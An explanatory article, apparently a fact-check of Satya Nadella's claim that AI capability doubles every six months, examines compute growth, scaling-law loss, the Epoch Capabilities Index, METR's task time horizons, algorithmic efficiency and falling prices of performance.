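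The leading laboratories can grow faster than the total supply of compute for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about 4x a year since 2023, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies start with a combined 20% share and continue to outgrow the total at that rate, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Competition for chips has already raised prices. By May 2026, when Epoch published its estimate, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, whereas Moore's law would lead customers to expect it to fall.

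Once the laboratories have little left to gain in their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch calculates that for the supply to keep growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two months later, a case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch thinks such growth in investment is feasible over a longer period only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, compute would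 still grow for years as companies added more and better chips, but it would not quadruple every year.

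## Did AI capability double every six months?

It depends on the measure. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has, in recent years, doubled every six months or faster, and the price of a given level of performance has halved even faster. But the broadest index of capability has no natural zero, so doubling is meaningless on that scale, and the prediction error that scaling laws describe has not come close to halving.

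### What doubling the compute does to the error

The best-known scaling law comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI. In their fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so each doubling of compute cuts loss by about 3.4%. Five doublings, or two and a half years at Nadella's pace, cut it by 16%. Halving it would take 20 doublings, or ten years and about a million times as much compute.

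Researchers at DeepMind revised the fit in 2022. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text, and they added a floor for the error that no amount of compute removes. With their constants, the removable part of the loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.15, so each doubling cuts that part by 10%. This rate is much faster than in the earlier fit, but it applies only to the removable part. For Chinchilla, the model they trained to test the idea, that part was only about an eighth of the total, so doubling the compute would have cut the whole loss by little more than 1%.

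### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Neither fit converts loss into ability, and figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest no fixed conversion exists. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives several models' pretraining loss and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks.

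| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

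The main reason is that developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan notes that this later stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Part of this apparent lack of change could be an artefact, because OpenAI's test set is small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o.

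Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of OpenAI's loss, starting in February 2026. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of that size in the ECI. Capability had risen while loss stood still, but it did not speed up to match when loss began to fall quickly.

Anthropic's loss fell 28% in 44 months, from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. A quantity that doubled every six months would have grown about 160-fold in that time.

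### An index with no zero

The ECI has a better claim to measure capability because it uses scores from finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

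The prediction depends only on the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the fit unchanged. The researchers can also stretch or shrink the scale if they adjust α to compensate. They therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, as the makers of temperature scales did. Because the zero is a choice, a score of 20 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 10, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

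Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to zero. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, or 66% more. The public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This puts GPT-4 at 125.8, so GPT-5 scores only 19% more. Another choice of zero would make GPT-5's score twice GPT-4's, and no experiment could settle which of these ratios is right.

The speed of improvement on such a scale can double, though, and it nearly did in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.35 units a year until then and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI reports that improvement on the public index sped up by 90% in the same month. However, the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Growth in METR's separate measure of task length also sped up in 2024, by about 40%, which supports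 the finding.

The break came a month before Nadella's speech, too recently to show in the data. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released eight days before he spoke, scored 128.3. The best publicly available models had gained 2.5 points in 14 months, well within the margin of error. Over the next 30 months the record rose by about 46 points, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3.

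Whether progress has sped up again is in dispute. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this reading in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The forum writer nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. Both accounts fit the scores, and which one is right matters more for forecasts than for Nadella's claim.

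### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon can double because it is measured in units of time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

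Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes under METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster growth in recent years. The table shows its figures converted from days to months, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

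| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.4 (5.3–7.3) | 6.5 |
| Since 2023 | 5.4 (4.2–6.9) | 4.3 (3.5–5.3) |
| Since 2024 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Over the whole period, then, Nadella's figure is very close, but growth since 2023 has been faster. On the expanded tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings in 32 months, which works out to one about every five months. If the horizon had doubled every six months, it would have reached only about two and a half hours.

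These doublings may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nadella spoke, the best models were in that easier range, with GPT-4o at about 5 minutes. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. Some of the very fast growth since 2024 probably comes from models crossing this range.

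The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human timings, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats failed human attempts and tasks that few people tried. Some choices raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A bias that grows with task length would still affect the doubling time. For example, if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, the real trend could be different, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

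By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure. The expanded set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. In March a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The researcher also doubted that METR could build tasks fast enough to measure what agents could actually do. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

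METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

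Horizons are much shorter outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implies. Four months at one company is thin evidence for a trend, though it fits with the results of a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its index.

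### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency also has a well-defined doubling, which happens when developers can reach the same performance with half the training compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in a 2024 study that this had happened about every eight months in language models since 2012, or 2.8x growth a year.

Ho and colleagues arrived at a faster rate with their capability scale. They modelled capability as

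C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability a given increase in compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for each frontier model and found that it had risen by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

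e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year, which means that efficiency doubled every 4.6 months.

This estimate is fragile because k comes from so few models. The first Llama generation alone gives 5x a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and Llama 2 gives 4x, which matches Nadella's claim of a doubling every six months. Across all three, the plausible range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

### The falling price of performance

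The doublings are fastest when measured by price. Nadella said in the Build keynote that GPT-4 had become 12 times cheaper in 14 months, or about 8.4x a year. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several benchmarks. That price fell by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. At those rates, the same money bought twice as much every 3.8 months at the slow end and every five or six weeks at the fast end.

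These figures measure how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. A customer who only needs GPT-4's performance benefits from the whole decline, but the decline does not make the best model better. The cost of a task also does not always fall as fast as the price per token, because reasoning models produce many more tokens before they answer.

### Combining compute and efficiency

Since compute and efficiency both improve, researchers often multiply them to get "effective compute". This is the amount of compute a developer would need to match a new model using the methods of some earlier year. If training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 6x, effective compute grows

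4 × 6 = 24x a year

and by the usual conversion it doubles every

12 × ln 2 / ln 24 ≈ 2.6 months

With the older efficiency estimate, effective compute grows about 11x a year and doubles every 3.4 months. It would double as slowly as every six months only if algorithms did not improve at all. If Nadella meant the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms, as he suggested in Berlin, he probably understated the pace.

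But effective compute is still an input to capability. In the equation above, each doubling of effective compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, to a model's capability score. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 on that scale, or about nine doublings. Few users would describe one ninth of that improvement as twice the capability.

The product also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale, although some methods may help only in very large models. It leaves out the computation a model uses to answer, so when a reasoning model scores higher by thinking for longer, the equation counts the gain as better training algorithms. The 4x growth comes from the largest training runs, but Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with several models that used much less compute, so efficiency must have contributed more to those models than the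 example implies. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years.

### Was "performance" doubling?

In late 2024, Nadella replaced "these things" with "performance", which made his claim true of some measures and undefined for others. It is roughly right for the length of software tasks over the long run, but it understates the growth since 2023. It also understates how fast the price of a given level of performance has fallen. The claim is undefined for the ECI, because doubling an ECI score has no clear meaning. Ordinary benchmark scores do have a zero, but they stop at 100%, so a model that gets 60% of the answers right can't double its score.

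Nadella's April 2025 statement to investors about model capabilities is closest to METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time, published the month before. He did not cite that estimate, which covered software tasks that a computer can grade, a much narrower subject than AI capabilities in general.
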